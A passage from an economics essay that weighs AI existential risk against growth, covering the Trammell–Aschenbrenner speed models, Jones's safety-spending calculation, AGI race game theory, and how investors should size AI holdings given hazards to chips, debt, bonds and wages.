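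The calculation also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment, since each laboratory needs its own. They say their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough.

Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's business essay *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite, but it stays positive as long as any state risk exists. They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high", and that growth below it involves no trade-off between consumption and total risk.

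The level depends on the mix of state risk and transition risk. Both cases assume a stretch of technology that lasts fifty years at today's speed, with safety beyond it, no policy response and ζ = 2. In the left-hand case, state risk is 0.2 percent a year and transition risk is 0.1 percent at today's speed. In the right-hand case, state risk is 0.1 percent and transition risk is 1 percent.

| Speed of progress, relative to today | Chance of catastrophe, mostly state risk | Chance of catastrophe, mostly transition risk |
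|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 63 percent | 42 percent |
| One third | 27 percent | 27 percent |
| Today's | 14 percent | 42 percent |
| Twice | 14 percent | 64 percent |
| Five times | 24 percent | 92 percent |

The safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk. It is 1.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so in the second case slowing down by about two thirds is safest. A positive safest speed can be well below the present one, so it doesn't follow from the paper that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, as 2PM concludes.

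### How well this applies to AI

AI may be much closer to the right-hand column, because most of the worry concerns what happens when developers first build and release systems with unknown properties. Gan's baseline assumes that state risk makes up half of the danger of an AI takeoff. If the share were much smaller, the argument for speed would be much weaker.

The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result doesn't cover speeding up only some of them. An AI boom could eventually bring forward vaccines and better monitoring, but AI itself would probably advance before these defences arrived.

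Safety may also depend more on time than on money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it depends only on how much time has passed. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. Technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k, where t is time in decades, while slowly improving institutions and safety methods divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the chance of survival is 82 percent. If faster progress raises k to 0.9, the chance falls to 37 percent, and if k reaches 1, eventual catastrophe is certain. Faster progress is harmful here because institutions and safety methods don't improve any faster with it. The result is less bleak if AI can also do safety research, since some of that work would then speed up too.

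A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation could be better than growth if today's hazard is low and the peak ahead is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. Suppose that growing past the peak carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and that today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Under stagnation, the cumulative risk would take about 700 years to reach 50 percent. In the model, stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe, but few people would accept a 50 percent risk now to avoid an equal risk spread over seven centuries, particularly if they could use some of that time to make growth safer. The same commenter suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

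Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger against permanent stagnation than against a limited pause on one technology. They don't present it as a case for leaving AI alone. In their model, growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their conclusion also requires policy that roughly balances consumption against safety, now or eventually, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from that.

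### How much to spend on safety

Jones takes AI as given in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody had worked out that 4 percent was the right amount.

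The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten or twenty years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

Spending might remove only some of the risk, which Jones represents with an equation that amounts to

remaining risk = δ₀·(1 − φ) + δ₀·φ·(1 − ξ)^G

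where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The number ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half. He has no evidence for φ or ξ, so he also tries a wide range of values.

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These figures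 leave out future generations, and counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

However, these shares look too high for a risk of 1 percent. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but sets income for the whole ten-year period equal to 1, which makes the cost ten times too small.

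Correcting for this changes the answer substantially. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, a selfish population should spend nothing on a 1 percent risk, and should spend 1 percent of GDP a year only if the risk is above about 2.6 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent therefore still has good reason to spend far more than 1 percent of GDP. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent would need to care about future people as well to justify any spending. If they count one future generation, the best share is about 2.7 percent.

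### What people spend now

Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, or 2,900 times as much.

Ord's estimate is old and covers every existential risk, and spending on AI safety has surely grown since. If Anthropic devoted 5 percent of its computing commitments for the year to September 2027 to safety research, the share Gan assumes, it would spend about $3.5 billion. But even $10 billion a year across the industry would be 0.03 percent of American GDP. In the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also judge current efforts insufficient.

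Safety spending is hard to define. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would include the consumption people lose to regulation and projects that guard against smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that companies' safety work is difficult to separate from improving the product. A chatbot that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Competition therefore pushes companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, but they neglect research on rare catastrophes because that research brings in no customers.

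### Why companies race anyway

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model becomes more careful as people grow richer, but rival countries may not. One commenter in a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that the fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however much they consume.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more companies compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

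They also find a critical market size above which companies expect to lose from AGI but race anyway. Below it, companies expect to gain. As a made-up example, suppose each company is equally likely to win, the winner gains 100, and every company loses 200 in a catastrophe. With two companies and a 10 percent risk, each expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200, a gain of 25. With five companies and a 20 percent risk, each expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200, a loss of 24. But a company that drops out still faces the catastrophe and can no longer win, so it expects to lose 40. Dropping out would make sense only if it cut the risk from 20 percent to below 12 percent.

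This helps explain why some chief executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Bueno de Mesquita tells UChicago Harris (2026) that companies may support common rules because those would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that could convincingly commit to moving slowly would lead its rivals to slow down too. Limits on computing power have mixed effects. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few companies they can also make it safer, because each company has enough to pursue both speed and safety. In a crowded market, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

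Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker conclusion about two rivals, such as the United States and China. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each side if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Each side compares its payoff from leading with its payoff from not leading. Both payoffs include the same expected damage, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision, and each side prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π. In the table, deployment costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster.

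| Who decides | Lowest value of AGI that justifies deployment, D = 100 | Lowest value, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A side that fears its rival will deploy first | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A side without a rival, counting only its own losses | 12 | 112 |
| A planner who counts both sides' losses | 23 | 223 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region widens as the potential damage grows.

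Believing that the rival is careless makes matters worse, because the most frightened participants then have the strongest reason to hurry. With D at 100, a side that thinks its own AGI is just one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's would deploy it even if it had no economic value.

The damage cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system when you hold back. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, so that no one deploys, the lowest acceptable value rises from 1.1 to 2.2 when D is 100 and to 12 when D is 1,000. The decision then depends on the size of the catastrophe and on how much each side's restraint affects the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it isn't in a racer's own interest. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes,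 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two companies choose their speed while facing a shared risk. A high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, although restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their capabilities from each other.

Tan considers two ways to change the payoffs. In one, a regulator makes whoever deploys first post collateral, which they forfeit if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To make deployers as cautious as the planner, the collateral would have to be twice D, which no one could pay if D is the loss from ending civilisation. Smaller collateral would still help, and it suits disasters that people survive.

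The other way is to share the prize. With D at 100, the follower would need to receive about 48 percent of the value of AGI for the leader to be as cautious as the planner. Outside inspection could calm the race while both sides are far from success, but Tan expects a last-minute sprint if a lagging side learns that its rival is about to win. Tan thinks a promise to share would reduce that danger. However, Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser would need a way to enforce the promise that still works after the race is over.

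## Comparing an AI investment with other investments

Most savers have no influence over the race between AI companies, so they have to take the danger as given and decide how much of their money to put into AI. To do that, they need to estimate how fast the AI asset will grow while it lasts, how likely a catastrophe is to end it in any given year, and what else they would lose in the same catastrophe.

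Suppose an AI asset grows 30 percent a year with a 10 percent yearly hazard of total loss, and a safe asset earns 5 percent, all compounded continuously. After 20 years, 100 invested in the AI asset has an expected value of about 5,460, compared with 272 in the safe asset. The AI asset's expected value is high because the investment is worth about 40,300 if it survives, but the chance of that is only 13.5 percent.

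### How much to hold

Let z be the share of wealth in the AI asset, which the investor keeps constant by trading. With growth g, safe return r and hazard h, wealth grows at r + z(g − r) until the asset fails, and then a fraction 1 − z remains. For someone with log utility (γ = 1), the expected yearly gain in utility is

r + z(g − r) + h·log(1 − z).

Raising z slightly adds g − r to this and takes away h/(1 − z). The best share makes the two equal. With other values of γ, an extra unit of wealth is worth (1 − z)^(−γ) times as much after the loss as before it, so the condition becomes g − r = h(1 − z)^(−γ). Solving for z gives

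z = 1 − (h/(g − r))^(1/γ).

In the example, h/(g − r) is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The best share is therefore 60 percent at γ = 1, 37 percent at γ = 2 and 26 percent at γ = 3. The table shows what 100 becomes after 20 years under each choice if, after a loss, the investor holds all the remaining money in the safe asset.

| Share in the AI asset | Best for | No loss in 20 years | Loss after 10 years | Loss on the first day |
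|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Someone who cares only about expected money | 40,343 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 percent | γ = 1 | 5,460 | 487 | 109 |
| 37 percent | γ = 2 | 1,708 | 431 | 172 |
| 26 percent | γ = 3 | 1,013 | 387 | 200 |
| 0 | – | 272 | 272 | 272 |

An investor with 60 percent in AI does worse than they would have with just the safe asset only if the loss comes within about six years. There is a 46 percent chance of that, and even then they end up with more than they started with.

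An investor who starts with 60 percent of their wealth in AI and never trades will have about 95 percent in AI after ten good years, and will lose nearly all their wealth if the AI asset then fails. To stay at 60 percent, they have to sell about a tenth of the AI holding in each good year.

The rule comes from a problem that Kopeliovich, Pokojovy and Bernatska (2024) solve in *On Merton's Optimal Portfolio Problem with Sporadic Bankruptcy for Isoelastic Utility*, for a stock that can go bankrupt at a random time. The rule leaves out ordinary price swings, which would lower the best share further. It fits best when the investor has a short horizon or can buy a similar asset after a failure. If the failure ends the opportunity for good, Kopeliovich and colleagues find that investors with γ above 1 should hold less the longer their horizon. In the example, the best share for someone investing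 for 20 years falls from 37 to 30 percent at γ = 2 and from 26 to 20 percent at γ = 3. These investors need more in reserve because they would lose the remaining years of rapid growth as well as their money in a failure.

### Estimating growth and hazard

The growth rate in the rule is what the investor earns on each pound while the asset survives. For someone who owns a machine that builds copies of itself, this is the rate at which the machines multiply. For a shareholder it can be much lower, because the share price may already reflect that growth. If buyers cared only about expected returns, they would bid up the price until the asset returned 15 percent a year while it survived, which is the safe 5 percent plus 10 percent for the hazard. At that price, an investor following the rule would put no money into the asset.

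An investor should hold none of the asset if g − r is at or below h. *Optimal Strategies for a Long-Term Static Investor* (2013) derives a more general condition for assets whose price can jump, which reduces to this one when the jump is a total loss. An investor who expects 30 percent growth with a 10 percent hazard therefore believes either that the market has underestimated the asset or that other buyers are very averse to risk.

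The growth estimate for chips depends on how long they last. Suppose a chip costs 100 and brings in 40 a year after running costs. Its buyer earns about 10 percent a year if it lasts three years, 29 percent if it lasts five and 33 percent if it lasts six. If the return is 10 percent and the hazard and safe return are the same as before, the buyer should hold no chips.

Companies disagree about how long servers last. An April article in Fortune (2026) contrasts estimates of about three years with the five to six years that Amazon's Andy Jassy gave shareholders. According to Hudson Labs, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, which cut its net income by $1 billion, while Meta lengthened its own to 5.5 years and added $2.6 billion. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, and estimated that using it would cut the reported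 earnings of the big cloud companies by more than $176 billion over several years, according to the National Law Review. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found the evidence mixed, because shortages have kept older chips in demand but rapid innovation could shorten their lives.

Errors in the estimated hazard or growth rate change the best share a lot. At γ = 2, the best share is 55 percent if the hazard is 5 percent, 23 percent if the hazard is 15 percent, and zero if it is 25 percent. If growth is 20 percent instead of 30 percent, the best share falls from 37 percent to 18 percent.

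An investor who is unsure of the hazard can start from the average and adjust. If the hazard is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent a year, an investor with log utility should begin with 60 percent in AI, as if the hazard were 10 percent. If the asset survives ten years and its true hazard has not changed, the expected hazard for the next year falls to about 7.7 percent, and the best share in AI rises to 69 percent.

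### What else goes in the same event

The rule counts the full risk of a loss specific to one asset, but investors can reduce that risk by diversifying. If two AI companies had the same growth and hazard and failed independently, an investor with γ = 2 should put 37 percent of their wealth in each. If one event would destroy both, the limit is 37 percent for the two together. The "sweeping regulatory responses" that Anthropic warned investors about would be a shared event of this kind.

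Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates central banks, compared the AI boom to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, which all ended in a reversal of investment.

A shared event can also damage investments meant to be safe. If an AI failure also cut the value of the investor's other holdings by 30 percent, the best AI share at γ = 2 would fall from 37 percent to 24 percent, because the investor would be poorer when the loss came. *Portfolio choice with jumps* (2009) similarly finds that when a jump hits all risky assets at once, investors who come to think the jump is more likely sell all of them indiscriminately and move into the riskless asset.

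Extinction has the opposite effect on the rule. It affects every asset and kills the owner, so the investor's utility afterwards is the same whether they held AI shares or government bonds. Because the loss doesn't depend on z, it doesn't affect the choice between assets. If 4 of the 10 points of hazard are extinction, the investor should count only the other 6, and the best share at γ = 2 rises from 37 percent to 51 percent.

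| What the 10 percent hazard consists of | Investor's best AI share at γ = 2 | What society loses |
|---|---|---|
| One company fails and rivals take its customers | 37 percent | Little |
| AI fails and other investments lose 30 percent | 24 percent | A large part of its wealth |
| Half company failure, half extinction | 55 percent | Possibly everything |
| Extinction only | All of it | Everything |

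Extinction risk weakens the motive to save. Someone with log utility who discounts the future at 2 percent a year, because of impatience and their own mortality, should spend 2 percent of their wealth annually. An extinction hazard of 2 percent a year would raise that to 4 percent, but it wouldn't change how they should divide the rest between AI and other assets.

### Why a planner would choose differently

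A private investor can therefore ignore a risk that a planner would put first. Jones's calculation for the average American implied that, to be worth the risk, AI has to add about 6 percentage points to the growth of the whole economy for each point of yearly extinction hazard. If AI assets make up a tenth of all capital and grow 25 points faster than the rest, they add 2.5 points. A planner would then accept a hazard of up to about 0.4 percent a year and would reject the 4 percent hazard that the investor left out of the rule.

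An investor has no selfish reason to count the extinction risk that AI investment adds, because selling their own shares would hardly change it. If, for illustration, an extra $1 billion of AI investment raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected deaths among 8 billion people would be 8,000. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $80 billion. Even at $1 million a life, the loss would be eight times the investment. The investor's expected loss from the risk to their own life, valued at $10 million, would be only $10.

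Private investors also count some losses that a planner would mostly ignore. If a rival builds a better model and takes a company's customers, the company's shareholders may lose everything while the customers are better off. A planner would count only the real waste, such as specialised equipment that nobody else can use. An investor's hazard estimate can therefore be too high or too low for social purposes, and adjusting it requires knowing what makes up the 10 percent.

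### Halts and stranded capital

Land, bonds and people's skills survive a halt. Chips and data centres also survive physically, but they may lose most of their value because no other use pays as well. If a chip's value falls evenly over its life, a two-year halt costs the owner of a new chip two thirds of its value if that life is three years and one third if it is six. The loss is smaller if the halt also stops the development of better chips.

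Investors should hold much more of the AI asset if the event would destroy only part of its value. If the asset kept half its value, an investor with γ = 3 should hold 83 percent of their wealth in it instead of 26 percent, and one with γ = 2 should invest all their wealth in it and borrow a little to buy more.

Debt can turn a partial loss into a total loss for the owners. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 and its owners borrowed 60 to build it. If a halt cuts its value to 50, the owners lose their entire investment of 40 and the lenders lose 10. The Bank of England says that AI debt so far has mostly financed buildings and facilities, usually over more than ten years, although a data centre can quickly become outdated if it can't support the latest chips. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. Lenders who finance chips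 over ten years would be exposed even without a halt. Suppose a company buys chips for 100 that lose their value evenly over five years, and borrows 70 of the cost, to be repaid evenly over ten. After three years, the chips are worth 40 and the company still owes 49.

This debt has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion for the year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, have also promised future payments that don't appear as debt. The Bank of England puts their exposure, including these commitments, at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

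The contracts determine who would bear a loss. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company owns the data centre and borrows from private lenders. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the payments. The hyperscaler's shareholders bear most of the loss if it has to keep paying rent during a halt, but the lenders bear most of it if the hyperscaler can end the lease.

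Many savers lend to AI companies indirectly, without having chosen to. EconoTimes reports that, according to the Federal Reserve, mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks are among those that could lose money if the AI boom reverses. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026) explains that funds tracking a bond index must buy more of a company's debt as it borrows more. Hyperscalers made up about 3 percent of American investment-grade bond indices in September. A saver who sells AI shares to buy a corporate bond fund therefore reduces their exposure to AI but doesn't eliminate it.

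### Insurance

The safe share of a portfolio works as insurance against the AI asset failing. Each pound in the safe asset costs the investor 25 pence a year in lost growth but survives a failure. With a 10 percent hazard, a fair price for the same protection would be 10 pence, and an insurer could charge 15 pence and still leave the investor better off. At γ = 2, the investor would then put everything into AI and insure 82 percent of it. Their wealth would grow by 17.8 percent a year instead of 14.2 percent, and they would keep 82 percent of it after a loss instead of 63 percent.

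Insurers can cover company failures only if the failures are mostly independent. If 100 independent companies each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, about ten fail each year and the premiums from the others cover the claims. If one law or accident stopped all 100, no insurer that covered them could pay.

The insurance that companies do buy mostly covers harm to other people, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. The main one excludes generative AI from general liability policies, including claims for bodily injury and property damage, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A lawyer quoted in Carrier Management (2026) has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for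 permission to use the new wording. Seven insurers account for over 60 percent of AI-exclusion filings, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

It isn't clear how many policies have changed. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Other policies may still pay. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may cover the income a business loses when an AI system fails.

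If insurance doesn't cover the harm, the company has to compensate victims itself, which adds to its shareholders' risk. If the damages exceed what the company is worth, the victims bear the rest. Insurance therefore affects who bears a loss more than how large it is, though an insurer that must pay has a reason to insist on precautions.

### When AI takes the wages too

The rule applies to all of a person's resources, including future wages. Consider a worker with 40 in savings and future wages worth 60 today. If an AI company's failure would not affect those wages, they act as a safe asset. At γ = 2 the worker can hold 37 in AI, which is 37 percent of their total resources but more than 90 percent of their savings. A retired person with 100 in savings and no wages should also hold 37.

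But if a few owners capture the returns from AI, workers could lose their wages while AI shares rise. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year that the worker's wages disappear for good and AI shares double. A worker without AI shares would then have 40 of the original 100 left, and an extra unit of wealth would be worth about six times as much to them as before at γ = 2. This risk raises the best holding of AI shares from 37 to 40 at γ = 2, which is all of the worker's savings, and from 26 to 31 at γ = 3. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, bases a model of AI share prices on this motive to hedge against lost wages.

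AI shares won't help a worker if whoever takes control of the AI stops honouring them. A worker also can't buy every investment that would gain value, because much of the return may go to founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet.

### Seven investments side by side

The entries for land, education and safety research come from reasoning in the growth models, since markets price these investments poorly or not at all. The misalignment column covers only failures that people survive, because extinction would make every investment in the table worthless.

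| Investment | Growth in an AI boom | Halt | Misalignment | Capture | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company shares | Fastest, unless the price already reflects it | Sales stop but computing bills continue | Damages, lost customers, perhaps a ban | Worthless if seized; may rise if workers lose out | Shareholders, then lenders and uninsured victims |
| Chips and data centres | High income, but chips last perhaps three to six years | Stranded, and chips become outdated | Usable with another model | Easy to seize, valuable to whoever holds them | Owners, then bond funds, pension funds, insurers and banks |
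| Broad share index | Between AI and the rest | Falls sharply | Falls if many firms rely on the same AI | Firms outside AI may lose their profits | Savers and pension funds |
| Government bonds | Low; long bonds fall if interest rates rise | Often rise | Safe if the state still functions | Depends on who controls the state | Bondholders and taxpayers |
| Land | Rents rise with output if land stays scarce | Keeps most of its value | Keeps its value if people control it | Can't be moved, so easy to tax or seize | Landowners |
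| Education | Falls as AI takes over tasks | Rises, as people are needed again | Rises if people must step in | Nobody can take the skill, but its pay may vanish | Workers and their families |
| Safety research | Little income for the funder | The knowledge survives | Lowers the hazard itself | Some protection against theft and misuse | Funders pay for it; everyone suffers if it fails |

A broad share index can still leave an investor heavily exposed to AI. The Bank of England calculates that AI companies make up about half of the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022, so someone with 60 percent of their wealth in that index has about 30 percent in AI companies. Many of these are large firms with other businesses, so they are unlikely to lose everything. But the Bank tested a scenario in which investors lower their expectations for AI and American shares fall by 45 percent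 over six quarters. The same saver would lose 27 percent of their wealth, even without an accident or shutdown.

Government bonds hold their value better in some interruptions than they do if AI succeeds. If AI sped up growth and the market interest rate rose from 5 percent to 10 as a result, a 20-year bond paying 5 percent would lose about 43 percent of its value. Bills that mature within months would lose almost nothing, so they are closer to the safe asset in the example. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* quotes a strategist who expects American government bonds to gain in a slowdown and heavily indebted AI borrowers to suffer.

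Government bonds may not be a safe alternative to AI investments. The Federal Reserve's *FEDS Notes* report that long-term government bonds in major economies fell along with shares during the Middle East conflict in 2026. According to the Bank of England, investors are counting on AI growth to help governments carry their debts, so disappointment about AI could reduce the value of the most indebted countries' bonds.

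Land is the closest thing in the table to a hedge against both outcomes. Its rents rise with output if land keeps a constant share of income, as in the models with fixed resources, and a halt doesn't destroy it. However, a plot whose price depends on a planned data centre doesn't hedge against a halt.

Education earns its highest return when AI investments do not pay off. Suppose a degree costs 100 and adds 10 a year to wages for 40 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the added wages are worth 173. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that AI makes the skill worthless, the value falls to 134. At 10 percent it is only 67, less than the cost. The degree stops being worthwhile when the annual chance reaches just under 5 percent. This calculation leaves out the degree's value to other people after a halt, which students have no reason to count.

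Safety research also benefits people who don't pay for it. A company that cuts its own annual hazard from 10 percent to 9 percent raises the expected value of its asset after 20 years by 22 percent, so shareholders have good reason to pay for reliability and security. But they receive almost none of the benefit from work that lowers the risk of extinction.

Investors who own the whole market have more reason to care about risks that affect all companies than investors who own one company. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company 2 percent of its value and spares every company, including this one, an expected loss of 0.5 percent. Someone who owns only that company loses 1.5 percent on net. If the company makes up 5 percent of the market, an index fund bears a cost of 0.1 percent and gains 0.5 percent, for a net gain of 0.4 percent. But the fund would need enough votes to insist on the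 measure, and public shareholders at Anthropic won't have them.

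## What interest rates and share prices say

An investor who follows the portfolio rule has to guess how fast an AI asset will grow and how likely it is to fail. Bond and share prices might give better estimates, because they reflect the guesses of millions of investors with money at stake. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 to 50 years.

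### Why a boom and an extinction would both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later want more interest before they will lend, just as expected growth raised the British Treasury's discount rate. If ρ is the rate of impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and σ is the same number as γ in the utility formula, they are content to lend neither more nor less when

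r = ρ + σg.

With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent, because hardly anyone would save and many people would want to borrow against their future wealth.

A risk of extinction raises ρ, just as extra impatience would, so a 1 percent yearly risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect rapid growth or that they see a high risk of extinction.

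The 31 percent applies only if everyone is certain of the boom. Suppose investors see some chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 percent in five years and stay there. A bond pays the same amount either way, but the payment would be worth very little to people who had become so rich. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the futures without a boom. The table applies the rule, with σ = 1, to bonds that make a single payment at maturity.

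| Chance of the boom | 10-year real interest rate | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.8 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 100 percent | 17 percent | 26 percent |

A 10 percent chance of a boom adds less than one percentage point to the 10-year interest rate. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years adds 1.05 points, and a 10 percent chance of a boom cannot add more than that at any value of σ.

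### What inflation-linked bonds show

Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields (the yearly return to a buyer who holds them until they mature) measure real interest rates directly. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Chow and colleagues. The later ones are monthly averages from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) and ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

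| Bond | Date | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| British 50-year | Autumn 2021 | −2.4 percent |
| US 10-year | March 2022 | Below −1 percent |
| US 10-year | End of 2022 | 1.6 percent |
| US 10-year | June 2026 | 2.18 percent |
| US 10-year | October 2026 | 2.78 percent |
| US 30-year | Average for 2022 | 0.7 percent |
| US 30-year | End of 2022 | 1.6 percent |
| US 30-year | December 2025 | 2.58 percent |
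| US 30-year | April 2026 | 2.66 percent |

To test whether real yields predict growth, Chow and colleagues compared them with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, using records that begin between 1985 and 1999. Higher yields usually came before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Taken at face value, this relationship and the American 10-year yield at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6 percent. But the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than there are points on the charts.

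*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the fuller paper, adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds the same link.

There is much less evidence on extinction risk. "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" reports essentially no research on how it affects interest rates, and relies instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither shows that a whole market would react to a shared danger.

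The American 10-year yield rose by about 1.2 percentage points between the end of 2022 and late 2026. If expectations of transformative AI explained the whole rise, the arithmetic behind the table would put the chance of a boom starting in five years at about 15 percent, or the chance of extinction within ten years at about 11 percent. Those expectations probably explain only part of it. A Reuters columnist attributes some of this year's rise in borrowing costs to an oil shock, and more of it to spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Companies that borrow on that scale push up interest rates even if they expect nothing more than good profits.

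Technology firms' investment is also evidence about expectations. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect about twice as much in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But a firm can increase its profits by taking customers from other firms or wages from workers, so the spending is a weaker sign of growth in the whole economy. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

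If the rule is right, current yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that a boom is likely within a few years, since a 50 percent chance would put the 10-year rate near 8 percent. Yields don't rule out a 10 percent chance, because the rule is too imprecise to detect one. It predicts a rate of 3 percent even for an economy with no prospect of a boom, which is higher than the actual yield.

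### Reasons why rates might stay low

The rule assumes that everyone shares in growth. If only the owners of AI expect to get rich, everyone else may go on saving. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would dominate the market. They add that growth of 30 percent could hardly happen without benefiting most people.

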